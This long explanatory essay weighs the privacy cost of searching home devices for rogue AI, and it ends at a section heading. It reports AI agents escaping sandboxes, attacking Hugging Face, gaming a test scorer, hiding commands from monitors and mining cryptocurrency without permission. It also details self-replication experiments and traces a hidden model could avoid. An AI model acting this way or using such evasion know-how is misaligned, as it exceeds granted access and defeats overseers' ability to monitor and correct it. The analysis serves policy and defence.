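# The civil liberties cost of detecting rogue AI running on consumer devices

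## What a rogue AI on home devices would be, and why someone would have to search for it

A rogue AI is an AI model that acts and keeps itself running without being controlled by its developer or the owner of the machine it runs on. A company can shut down such a model on its own servers but not on someone's home computer or TV box, where anyone who wants to stop it must first find it. Finding it means examining networks and devices that nearly all belong to uninvolved people. A search method exposes more of these people the more often it errs and the more widely it reaches, so how well the methods work has to be considered together with how they affect civil liberties. The main concern is privacy, but the searches also affect the security of the home and the freedom to run software of one's own choosing.

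### Weights, inference and agents

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that were adjusted during training until the model's output was good enough. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on any hardware that can hold it, with or without the developer's permission. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. For most people, inference happens in a company's data centre, which receives their question and sends back an answer while the weights stay where they are. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so anyone may download and run it, and hobbyists, students and small firms do so for ordinary reasons.

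A model on its own only turns input into output. To act, it needs an agent program, which is ordinary software that gives the model a task, reads the reply, carries out any commands in it and feeds back the results for another round. The program and the model's weights may be on different machines, and the program may switch models partway through a task. In *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, Collins (2026) reported that Irregular, a testing lab, had seen agents do this without being told to.

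A model self-exfiltrates when it copies its own weights out of its developer's systems. It self-replicates when it installs and starts working copies of itself, or of another model, on other machines. Researchers have already got models to self-replicate in experiments. Enough machines running these copies would form a botnet, a large group of devices secretly controlled by software their owners never knowingly installed.

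Anyone searching for such a model can use two kinds of information, content and metadata. Content is the substance of a communication, such as the words of an email or a question to a chatbot. Metadata records who connected to whom, when, and how much data passed between them. Encryption hides the content from onlookers but leaves much of the metadata visible. If a home computer sends forty gigabytes abroad between two and four in the morning, the internet provider can see that transfer without reading what was sent. But the provider can't tell from the volume alone whether it was a model or a backup of holiday videos.

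### Three different things to search for

The term "rogue AI on home devices" can refer to any of three situations, and a search designed for one can miss the other two.

The most alarming kind is a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, whose weights have been copied out of the laboratory that trained it. The file is secret, so no innocent household has a reason to hold it, and a match would be close to proof. It is also very large, which limits where it can run. One reader of *…but have the weights left the server?*, a blog post about an incident in July 2026, casually remarked that a big model would have to spread itself across many users' machines, because anybody who owns a hundred gigabytes of fast graphics memory would probably notice something using it all.

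A small open-weight model that spreads by itself is less dangerous and harder to single out. The file is free to download, so nobody has to steal it, and it fits on a decent home computer. Finding it on a device proves only that the device holds popular software. An infected machine differs from a hobbyist's in how the file got there and who controls the model, and the weights contain no evidence of either.

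Another kind of rogue AI is an agent program that runs on a home device while its model runs somewhere else. It rents inference with stolen money or uses another customer's credentials, so it needs a supply of working accounts but no graphics card. A search for huge files or overworked hardware would not find it, and its traffic could look like that of a person using a coding assistant. The company running the model can cut the program off, but only if it works out which customer account the program is using.

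### Why the developer cannot simply turn it off

Jan Leike, then co-lead of an AI alignment team at OpenAI, described the problem in 2023, when it was still largely a thought experiment. His rule of thumb was that developers control a model if it is running on their servers. Once a copy runs on someone else's server, the developer can contact the machine's administrator, but that person may not answer or cooperate, and legal ownership of the model does little to speed up the process. Leike also thought a successful exfiltration was probably irreversible, because copies and backups are easy to make and finding all of them is very hard.

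Leike thought an escaped model would most likely fail to keep up with the laboratories at building better models, so its abilities would become outdated. It might then find a way to pay its computing bills, most obviously through crime. He expected this to cause chaos and harm, though not necessarily catastrophe. He pictured the model paying for cloud servers, which at least have professional administrators, whereas a home device is run by a householder who doesn't know it needs administering.

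According to DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, which would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle or shut down their models. That requirement could help against a model still inside a lab, or an agent program that pays a lab for inference, but it would not help against a copy of the weights running on a home computer.

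### The July 2026 incident

The sponsors of that bill cited a real event as their example. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with little or no internet access. The sandboxes could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory, which could reach the internet. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes how agents used the store as a message board by leaving files in it for one another, and how by 26 May they had exploited it to send requests to the outside world. An internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June an alarm led staff to the message board, and the on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an Artifactory outage. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

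A day later agents were back on the internet. They were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and datasets, might hold material about the test. On 10 July one of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

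Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for the research groups METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first account said the agents were looking for the test's answers. In both accounts, the agents were cheating on a test rather than trying to escape.

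Hugging Face noticed first, and announced on 16 July that it had detected an autonomous attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a separate burst of activity inside OpenAI's systems set off an alarm. Its staff linked that activity to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. By then, twelve days had passed since the agents regained internet access and nearly eight weeks since they first gained it. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter companion to the technical report, OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

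The word "rogue" is open to argument here. A speaker quoted in Fortune (2026) thought the language risky, and said of a similar case at Anthropic that the agents had done exactly what people told them to do. OpenAI's agents fit half of the definition. They acted outside anyone's control, but according to the published accounts they ran on inference that OpenAI was supplying, so OpenAI could end them by ending the tests. They left a Python script running on Hugging Face's machines that fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds. This is very nearly the same as an agent program whose model runs elsewhere, with a small piece of code on a stranger's computer linked to the model by a small amount of traffic to a well-known website.

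### Did any weights leave?

If agents could roam for days before OpenAI knew, one of them might also have copied itself to another computer. *…but have the weights left the server?* argues that OpenAI should demonstrate that no copy is running on someone else's computer, and that the public should demand the same after every escape from a sandbox. It grants that a stray copy does not seem all that likely, but argues that the burden of proof should be on OpenAI. Other safety-critical industries, it notes, have to show failure rates of around one in a million and support them with detailed arguments, whereas people were treating this incident as over although nobody had asked whether a copy had escaped.

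Sceptics replied by describing how laboratories normally set up their machines. An inference server holds the weights and answers requests, a scaffold server runs the agent program, and an execution server carries out the agent's commands. These are almost certainly separate systems and probably separate physical computers. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox has broken out of the execution server, but the weights are stored elsewhere. Companies limit how much data can leave that system because a rival who obtained the weights could do them great financial damage. To reach the weights, the agent would have to cross much of the company's internal network, presumably setting off alarms.

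This is a sound argument about the usual case, but the technical report makes it somewhat weaker than it looked in July. On 19 July agents moved through OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. More than two hours after the first alarm, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they reached any server holding weights. The outside investigators cannot settle whether they did, because their review stopped at 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which fits poorly with that finding. Records of the traffic leaving the weight servers would be better evidence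 than any transcript, but the report contains none.

OpenAI (2026) wrote on 28 July, in an update to its first public notice, that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. According to the technical report, staff had locked down the weights of the whole model family by 23 July, but then found one more little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. The company thus took six more days to find the last version, even on its own premises and with every legal and technical power to act. These precautions were sensible whether or not a copy had got out. OpenAI does not report that any weights left, but it does not expressly rule it out either. The largest file whose size it gives is a 731-megabyte dataset, which is tiny beside a frontier model, and the agents were bringing that file in.

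There is no confirmed public case of a model exfiltrating its own weights. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, published in October, reports that AIs have broken into and out of computer systems, but lists full escape among the activities that "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". The lack of confirmed cases is only limited evidence that no model has escaped. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. A copy that nobody can detect would not appear in the public record. For now, searching people's homes for such a model would mean searching for something that nobody has shown to be there.

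### Where a search could look

The network is the most convenient place to start looking. Internet providers can keep flow records, which log the addresses, time and volume of a connection but not its content. They could search these records for signs that a model is being copied between machines or that an agent is sending requests to a model. Because the records cover every subscriber, such a search also creates two risks for households that host no rogue AI. The provider, or a police officer with access to its logs, might infer details of their private lives, and a large game download might make them suspects. Engineers measure the second risk by the false positive rate, the share of clean devices that a detector wrongly flags.

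Searching the device itself gives better evidence but intrudes more. Makers of antivirus software and operating systems receive endpoint telemetry, the reports a device sends about its files, processes and behaviour, and could start checking it for known AI models. They could also use client-side scanning, which checks private files or messages on the user's device against a list or with a classifier. The owner of a clean computer would want to know who draws up the list and whether a scanner introduced to find AI models will later look for other things. The second concern is usually called mission creep, the use of a power for purposes other than the one a legislature or court granted it for.

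Signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals by states, can take in traffic that no single provider sees, including traffic that crosses borders. Some of it is bulk collection, in which an agency gathers the data of a whole population or cable and then searches it. The people whose data is collected this way have done nothing to attract attention. Even before anyone searches for a model, there is the question of whether a state may hold records of millions of people's communications because one of their machines might be running a rogue AI.

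## What a running model gives away: size, traffic, computation and electricity

A search for rogue AI, whether on the network, on a device or at an international cable, has to look for traces that a model leaves. A model takes up memory, and copying it to another machine means transferring its weights. While it runs, it keeps a processor busy and uses electricity. These quantities depend mostly on the model's size and the hardware it runs on, so anyone can estimate them before a rogue AI has been found in a home. The estimates show which traces would stand out in an ordinary household and which would be hard to distinguish from streaming films, playing games or boiling a kettle.

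### How large the file is

Engineers also call a model's weights its parameters, and developers usually announce how many a model has. The memory they need is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

where the 8 converts bits into bytes. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, but people with modest hardware tend to use versions in which each number has been rounded to about 4 bits. This rounding, known as quantisation, costs some accuracy and makes the file four times smaller. A model with 26 billion parameters then needs 13 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500.

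The formula gives a minimum. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes installing a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, on a cheap single-board computer that already controlled part of the house. By the formula, the file should be 500 megabytes, but it is 768, probably because quantised files usually keep some numbers at higher precision. A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

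At the other extreme, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) mentions estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some frontier models. Even at 4 bits per parameter, such a model would take up at least 2.5 terabytes, more than most home computers' drives can hold and far more than their memory can. File size would therefore help detect a stolen frontier model, but it would help little with Saxton's model, whose file is about as large as an hour of standard-definition video.

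### Moving the file to another machine

The time a transfer takes is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Many home connections upload much more slowly than they download, so a model would take longest on its way out of a house. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, 13 gigabytes (104,000 megabits) takes 5,200 seconds, or 87 minutes. The same calculation for other sizes, all at 4 bits per parameter, gives:

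| Parameters | Size of file | Upload at 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB | 3 minutes |
| 26 billion | 13 GB | 87 minutes |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | 7 hours |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 56 hours |
| 5 trillion | 2,500 GB | 12 days |

A family would probably notice an upload that filled its connection for 56 hours, because its video calls would stutter. The provider's flow records would also show half a terabyte going out. An 87-minute upload would be much easier to overlook.

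The best measurements of models being copied come from servers. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes more than a thousand experiments run for Palisade, a research group. The researchers told an agent to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the model there. They built the servers themselves, each with a single simple weakness and no defences.

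Open-weight models from the Qwen family copied themselves. The largest, with 122 billion parameters, produced a working copy in 9 of 47 runs, and one with 27 billion did so in 16 of 48. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused, and the largest model refused in 77 of its 124 runs.

Two closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, took the same test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of the runs it did not refuse, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. Both installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen rather than copies of themselves, and their own weights stayed with their developers throughout. The result shows that a closed model can set up another model on a stranger's machine, but not that it can obtain its own weights. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the most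 important finding was the speed of improvement. The success rate of Anthropic's models had risen from 6 to 81 percent within a year.

The Qwen file in these tests was about 119 gigabytes, or roughly 8 bits per parameter, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Over a home connection at 20 megabits per second, the transfer alone would take more than 13 hours, making the copying much slower and more conspicuous. In a separate test, Air and colleagues gave the 27-billion-parameter model a single prompt on one of four rented servers on three continents. It copied itself from each server to the next in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further help.

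An infected computer doesn't always have to upload anything, though. In some runs the agent had the new machine download the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, without anyone suggesting it. On the network this looks the same as a hobbyist's download from a popular website, and at 100 megabits per second a 13-gigabyte file takes about 17 minutes. Only a model with secret weights has to come from a machine that already holds a copy. Unusual uploads are therefore a better clue to a stolen frontier model than to a small open-weight model that spreads by itself.

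Air and colleagues think detection is possible in principle, and they list large transfers, unusual use of graphics processors, newly started inference software and network scanning as signs to look for. But they also found that the agents moved the files in several ways and set up each copy differently, so no fixed pattern would match them all. People who work with AI also transfer large models and start inference servers every day. This should cause fewer false alarms in homes than in data centres, since most households have never run a model of their own, but the false alarms would fall on the households that have.

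### Splitting one model across several devices

A model too large for one device can run on several. The calculations in a language model pass through a long series of layers, so each device can hold a few layers and send its intermediate result to the next device. The model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the amount of data sent from one device to the next is about

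bytes per hop = hidden size × 2

where the hidden size is how many numbers the intermediate result contains, and each number takes 2 bytes. With a hidden size of 4,096, one hop carries 8,192 bytes. A chain of 15 devices has 14 hops, so each token causes about 115 kilobytes of traffic in total.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in AI models, built a chain of this length from 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory (Zhou and Freeman, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, 12 October 2026). The team divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among the boxes, none of which had enough memory to hold the model alone. Together they produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to Saxton, so a reply of 300 tokens, or a couple of paragraphs, would take nearly 13 minutes.

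At that speed, a model with a hidden size of 4,096 would send about 3 kilobytes per second over each hop, much less than a music stream, or 276 megabytes a day. Input adds to this, because every token the model reads also has to go through all the layers. Reading a 10,000-token web page would send 82 megabytes over each hop. That might show up as a burst of traffic, but opening a few videos also causes one.

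An internet provider could see the traffic between the boxes only if they were in different homes. Devices in the same home exchange data through the home's own router, and the provider sees only what the router sends out to the internet. Fifteen boxes in one living room could therefore work together without the traffic between them appearing in a flow record. Few people own 15 TV boxes, but two laptops would have enough memory for a 13-gigabyte model. If the boxes were in 15 different homes, the providers could see small, steady streams between households for hours. This would look odd for a TV box, although video calls, online games and file-sharing programs can also connect homes directly.

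### Whether small models can spread yet

The researchers had installed the model on the TV boxes themselves. To test whether a model could install itself, they set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put an AI worm on one. A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. This one had instructions to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a working model running on each. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

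The study is mainly about models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, and GLM-5.2 is larger than that. The small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. One with 9 billion parameters got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware tested. When small models left notes for later copies of themselves, their success rate at this setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones, but none completed the whole process. So Anthropic has run a small model on cheap hardware and watched a larger one spread, but has not yet seen one model do both.

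Zhou and Freeman expect this to change soon. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and small models that copy their own weights to new devices may become possible shortly afterwards. This forecast extrapolates from a trend, and its date is only weeks away. They also expect such a model to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days, so each device would produce little network traffic. If the number doubled every three days, an infected device would make about one new copy in that time, which for a 13-gigabyte model means at most one 87-minute upload.

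Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, rejected the study's headline claim. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs were instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and he argued that it still had not shown what the headline claimed. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, Anthropic simplified the tests by removing some security steps. Zhou and Freeman themselves call the results an upper bound, for the reason Kurtzer gives, and write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

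Kurtzer is right that four successes in five trials are weak evidence of how far a worm would spread among real devices, many of which require a password. His objection matters less for detection. The TV boxes did run the 26-billion-parameter model, which needs the same memory and sends the same data between boxes however it got there.

### Which traces a worm could do without

A test a few months earlier used more varied machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built mainly at the University of Toronto and released on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. An open-weight model that fits on one 80-gigabyte data-centre graphics card directed the attacks. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines,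 or 61.8 percent of the network.

The test conditions favoured the worm. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, every machine could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software, an active firewall or any other defensive program. Guan and colleagues say they were testing how well the worm could reason about weaknesses, not whether it could get past active monitoring. In the main runs the worm also used a shared pool of graphics cards, so it did not have to install the model again as it spread. Installing the model worked in 22 of 32 attempts when the researchers tested it separately.

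Only five of the 33 machines counted as having a graphics card. The worm's design let copies on the other machines send requests to a machine that had one and get text back. This resembles an agent program whose model runs elsewhere, and it produces very little traffic. A token takes up about four bytes as English text, compared with the 8,192 bytes it takes up per hop when devices split a model's layers between them. A 10,000-token request is therefore around 40 kilobytes. The worm needed hundreds of such calls for each machine it attacked, but 300 of them would total only about 12 megabytes.

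The Toronto worm left some obvious traces. It regularly contacted other machines over unusual network ports, added its own login keys to the computers it entered, and reused stolen passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues recommend watching for these signs, but warn that the signs come from how this prototype was built. The researchers deliberately left out anything that would make it harder to detect, and a future worm might behave differently. A detector trained on the prototype's behavior could therefore do well in a laboratory but miss the next worm.

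Computation is much harder to avoid for a worm that uses a language model to work out its attacks, because some machine has to hold the weights and run hundreds of model calls for every target. Largely for this reason, the worm took about five days to reach half the network, whereas older worms that repeat one fixed attack can spread as fast as the network allows. Guan and colleagues expect the delay to shrink as hardware and models become more efficient.

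They also could not rely on the worm's logs, because it sometimes rewrote its own code, so they checked each machine independently to see whether it was infected. Anyone searching home computers would have the same problem with reports from a device that a rogue AI controls. Guan and colleagues note that a worm with administrator rights could be designed to hide its processor use, which is a reason to consider evidence from outside the device, such as the electricity it uses.

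### Processor load, heat and electricity

A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model uses all of its parameters, so each token takes about 54 billion operations. The 122-billion-parameter model needs more than four times as much memory but less than half as much arithmetic, because it uses only about 10 billion of its parameters for any one token. A detector would therefore underestimate the larger model if it measured only processor use, and the smaller model's computation if it measured only memory.

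A computer game also keeps a graphics card busy, but usually for a few hours while somebody is playing. Cryptocurrency mining, in which a computer earns digital money by repeating a calculation, tends to produce a flat load for days. An AI agent's load is more uneven, because the card works hard while the model writes and then waits while the agent program carries out a command. The model's weights usually stay in memory the whole time. This pattern might distinguish an AI model from a game or a mining program, but not a rogue AI from a student's coding assistant left to work overnight, because both machines are doing the same thing.

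A cryptocurrency mining load does not rule out a rogue AI either. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study by scientists linked to Alibaba in which an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

A desktop computer might draw 400 watts more when its graphics card is working than when it is idle. Three hours of gaming would then use an extra 1.2 kilowatt-hours, and a model that kept the card busy all day would use an extra 9.6. That is more than a typical British household's entire daily consumption of around 7 kilowatt-hours, and about a third of an average American household's. It would be easy to see on a meter, but other equipment can use as much or more. An electric car on a 7-kilowatt charger takes in 9.6 kilowatt-hours in under an hour and a half, and a purpose-built cryptocurrency mining machine drawing 3,500 watts uses 84 kilowatt-hours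 a day. An agent that spends most of its time waiting would use much less than 9.6 kilowatt-hours a day.

A TV box is much harder to detect from its electricity use. If running its share of a model adds 5 watts, the box uses an extra 0.12 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly enough to boil a litre of water. Even 15 such boxes in one home would add only 1.8 kilowatt-hours a day, or 75 watts around the clock, and an old freezer could use that much. Spread over 15 homes, they would not show up in any electricity record. Electricity use is therefore a fair clue to a graphics card that runs constantly, but it can't help find the cheap devices in Anthropic's study.

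Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. A computer using an extra 400 watts warms a room like a small heater and runs its fans loudly, while an overloaded TV box may get hot and play films badly. The owner can notice these signs without anyone monitoring the home, but is likely to blame dust, old age or a bad update.

An electricity company with smart meters can often see a home's use in half-hour steps, without access to any computer in it. The 400-watt load would add 0.2 kilowatt-hours to each reading. Police already use electricity records in other investigations, and a search of this sort would need no new equipment in most homes with such a meter. But it would need readings from every home in the area. Readings detailed enough to show a graphics card running through the night also give a good idea of when the residents get up, cook and go on holiday.

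## Watching the network: what internet providers can see

Data from a home device passes through the household's router, the internet provider's network and often one or more long-distance networks. The router can identify the device that sent it. The provider can compare traffic across all its customers but can't normally see inside their home networks, and the long-distance carriers see parts of many providers' traffic without knowing the customers' names. A search for a rogue AI could use data from any of these points, and each exposes something different about the household.

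### The home router and shared addresses

A router gives every device in the home a private address and replaces it with the home's one public address when the device contacts the internet. It must track which device each reply belongs to, so in principle it could show the owner that the TV box has spent all night exchanging data with strangers' homes. But most household routers delete these details within minutes or at the next restart. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, says recording and interpreting all of a home's traffic is beyond most internet users and probably many security experts.

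The provider normally sees only the public address, so a laptop, three phones and an infected TV box all look like one customer. Many providers also put several customers behind one public address, because the older but still common type of address, IPv4, has run short. An outsider who reports a shared address may be pointing at dozens of homes. To identify the right one, the provider needs a log of which customer was using which port numbers on that address at the second the activity occurred.

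Address sharing also stops outsiders from finding infected devices by scanning the internet. In *The $30 Trojan horse*, slides from Nokia's emergency response team for network attacks, Meyer (2026) reports that the botnets of 2016 to 2024 consisted largely of cameras and routers that anyone could reach from outside. Later botnets consist of TV boxes and phones that sit behind a router and mostly make outgoing connections, so an observer has to wait until one of them contacts somebody.

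### Flow records and domain lookups

The provider's equipment creates flow records by counting packets, the small pieces in which data travels, usually up to 1,500 bytes each. On busy networks it often counts only a sample, such as one packet in 1,000. Copying a 13-gigabyte model takes about 8.7 million packets, so the sample would contain about 8,700 of them and the copy would stand out. A 40-kilobyte request from an agent program to a model elsewhere takes about 27 packets, and the sample would miss all of them about 97% of the time.

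American federal law sets no general minimum for how long providers must keep these connection records, while British law lets the government order a provider to keep them for up to a year. Because the records are bulky, a provider under no such order may delete the detailed ones after days or weeks. A few weeks of records are enough to show when a household gets up, when it goes away and whether somebody works nights. The addresses also give some idea of which services the residents use, although thousands of websites may share one address.

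Domain lookups can show an internet provider which sites a household visits. Before a device contacts a website, it asks a server called a resolver for the address that belongs to the site's name. Providers run resolvers for their customers, so they can log lookups for a clinic, a trade union or a dating service, though not the pages that somebody reads there. If a device encrypts its lookups and sends them to another company's resolver, that company can read them but the home's provider can't.

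Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of Android TV boxes, encrypted its lookups in this way. It sent them to public resolvers run by Google and Cloudflare, according to *Kimwolf Exposed*, an analysis by the Chinese security firm QiAnXin XLab. This hid the name of its control server, the computer that gives a botnet its orders, from the victims' internet providers. But the name still appeared in Cloudflare's public ranking of the most requested names. It was second when a partner gave XLab a copy of the malware on 24 October 2025, and a week later it overtook Google. The ranking gave one of the clearest early signs of a huge botnet and exposed almost nobody, because it identifies no household and Cloudflare's policy is to delete its public resolver's logs within 25 hours.

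The simplest way to search flow records and lookups is to compare them with a list of known bad addresses. Spamhaus (2026), for example, tracks the addresses and domain names of servers that control botnets. A match is good evidence if the list is accurate and the server has no legitimate use, but the list can't include servers that nobody has found yet. The method also fails for an agent program that gets its inference from a commercial AI company, because listing that company's address would flag all its customers.

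Even a correct match does not prove a Kimwolf infection. On 20 January, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Infoblox, a security firm, had searched its customers' traffic for Kimwolf-related domain names. Nearly 25 percent of these organisations had looked one up since 1 October 2025. Infoblox explained that such a lookup meant somebody had used a device on the network to scan for vulnerable machines, but not that the scan had found any. The number of networks with a Kimwolf infection could be much smaller, and the lookups alone cannot show by how much.

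A provider can search for unusual volumes of traffic without a list. It compares each customer's traffic with their past traffic, or with that of similar customers, and looks into sudden changes. This works well when an infected device floods a website with junk, but poorly for a chain of TV boxes that each pass on a few hundred megabytes a day. A new cloud backup or visiting relatives can also cause a sudden change. To know what is normal for each customer, the provider has to keep a traffic history for all of them, including those it never flags.

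### Packet inspection and the shape of encrypted traffic

With deep packet inspection, the provider's equipment examines the contents of packets as they pass. Most web traffic is now encrypted, so the provider usually can't read messages or web pages. It can often still read the name of the server, which many devices send unencrypted when they open a connection, and it can always measure the size and timing of the packets. Storing every packet would take an enormous amount of space, so a provider would usually keep only the results of the inspection, or full copies of the packets for a few customers or a short time.

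Size and timing reveal a surprising amount about language models. A chatbot usually sends its reply in pieces as it writes, often one token at a time, and common encryption methods preserve the length of each piece:

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant

Packet sizes can reveal the lengths of successive tokens in an AI assistant's response. In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky used these lengths to reconstruct 29 percent of responses accurately and infer the topic of 55 percent.

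In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to recognise only the topic, but with a wider range of models. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into groups, to pick out the conversations about money laundering from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets. They tested the classifiers on wordings left out of the training.

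McDonald and Bar Or extrapolated the results to traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, a classifier could find a fifth of the money laundering conversations without flagging any others. When set to find half, it still made no false flags for eight of those models, but for the other nine at most about one flag in ten was correct. For Amazon's two Nova models, about 999 of every 1,000 flags were wrong even at the most cautious setting.

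The perfect scores are less reliable than they look. The published figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the total. One false alarm among 2,340 corresponds to 4.27 among 10,000. If there is one target conversation for every 10,000 unrelated ones and the classifier finds half of the targets, its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27), or 10.5 percent, a number that appears several times in the results. So a single wrongly flagged conversation can turn a perfect score into a poor one. A classifier that flags one in 2,340 unrelated conversations on average would produce no false alarms in such a test more than a third of the time. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise interpreting the results conservatively.

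The researchers recorded single questions on rented cloud computers, without a household's other traffic in the background. They expect the variety and noise of real networks to lower the accuracy, but think longer conversations and more training data could raise it.

The result is still uncomfortable for ordinary users. An internet provider can already tell from the server's address that a customer uses a particular AI service. If the provider, a government or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can also guess the topic, they might learn that someone is asking about an illness, a divorce or a protest. A correct guess can also be misleading. One of the target questions was whether it is "a no-no to launder money", which someone might ask with no intention of doing it.

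By November 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced fixes, while other companies had declined to do so or had not replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each piece of the reply so that its length reveals less. In a test on one model, this lowered the classifier's overall score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably no longer a practical one with current techniques.

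The same patterns could help find an agent program whose model runs on an unlisted server, because a long series of small, closely spaced packets looks like a model's reply. *Whisper Leak* does not test this, though recognising that a model is writing is probably easier than recognising what it is writing about. But such a classifier would also flag people using chatbots, and an agent program could avoid it by requesting each reply in one piece. The padding that protects the privacy of everyone who uses these services would also make the classifier less accurate, so a government that relied on the classifier would have a reason to discourage padding.

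### Backbone observers and peer-to-peer botnets

Long-distance carriers, or backbone operators, connect the networks of different providers. The American carrier Lumen reports that it can see traffic from 99 percent of public IPv4 addresses, the older kind of internet address, and that it monitors more than 200 billion flow records and domain lookups a day. These figures come from a company report that also promotes Lumen's security products. Seeing some of an address's traffic also doesn't mean seeing all of it, since data sent between two customers of the same provider may never reach a backbone.

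The wide view helps most with graph methods, which treat each address as a point and each connection as a line between two points. In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected devices pass commands to one another, so there may be no obvious control server to put on a list. But the devices have unusually many connections to one another or to the same few outside addresses. Harmless programs also connect homes to one another, so an analyst has to check an unusual pattern by other means before calling it a botnet.

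KadNap shows how such a check can work. In early August 2025, an algorithm at Lumen flagged more than 10,000 Asus devices, mostly home routers, that were contacting the same set of servers. Lumen's researchers found a malicious file on those servers. An infected router fetched a script at 55 minutes past every hour and then joined BitTorrent, a popular file-sharing network. There it used a lookup system called Kademlia, in which each computer stores addresses for only part of the network and passes a request to another computer closer to the answer. This hid the control servers among ordinary file-sharing traffic.

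The disguise was flawed because the same two computers came last before the control servers in every sample since August, whereas the last computer in the chain changes over time in a true Kademlia network. KadNap had grown to about 14,000 infected devices a day, 60 percent of them in the United States, and it used only three or four active control servers at a time. Lumen does not report how long the botnet had existed before August, or how many harmless groups its algorithm flags. It advises owners to check for devices that contact public BitTorrent servers or known KadNap devices. Checking for BitTorrent contact alone would also flag everyone who uses it to share files.

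The chain of TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment had no control server shared by thousands of devices. If its 15 boxes were in different homes, a graph would show 14 long-lasting connections between households, and a single observer might see only a few of them.

### How the TV-box botnets came to light

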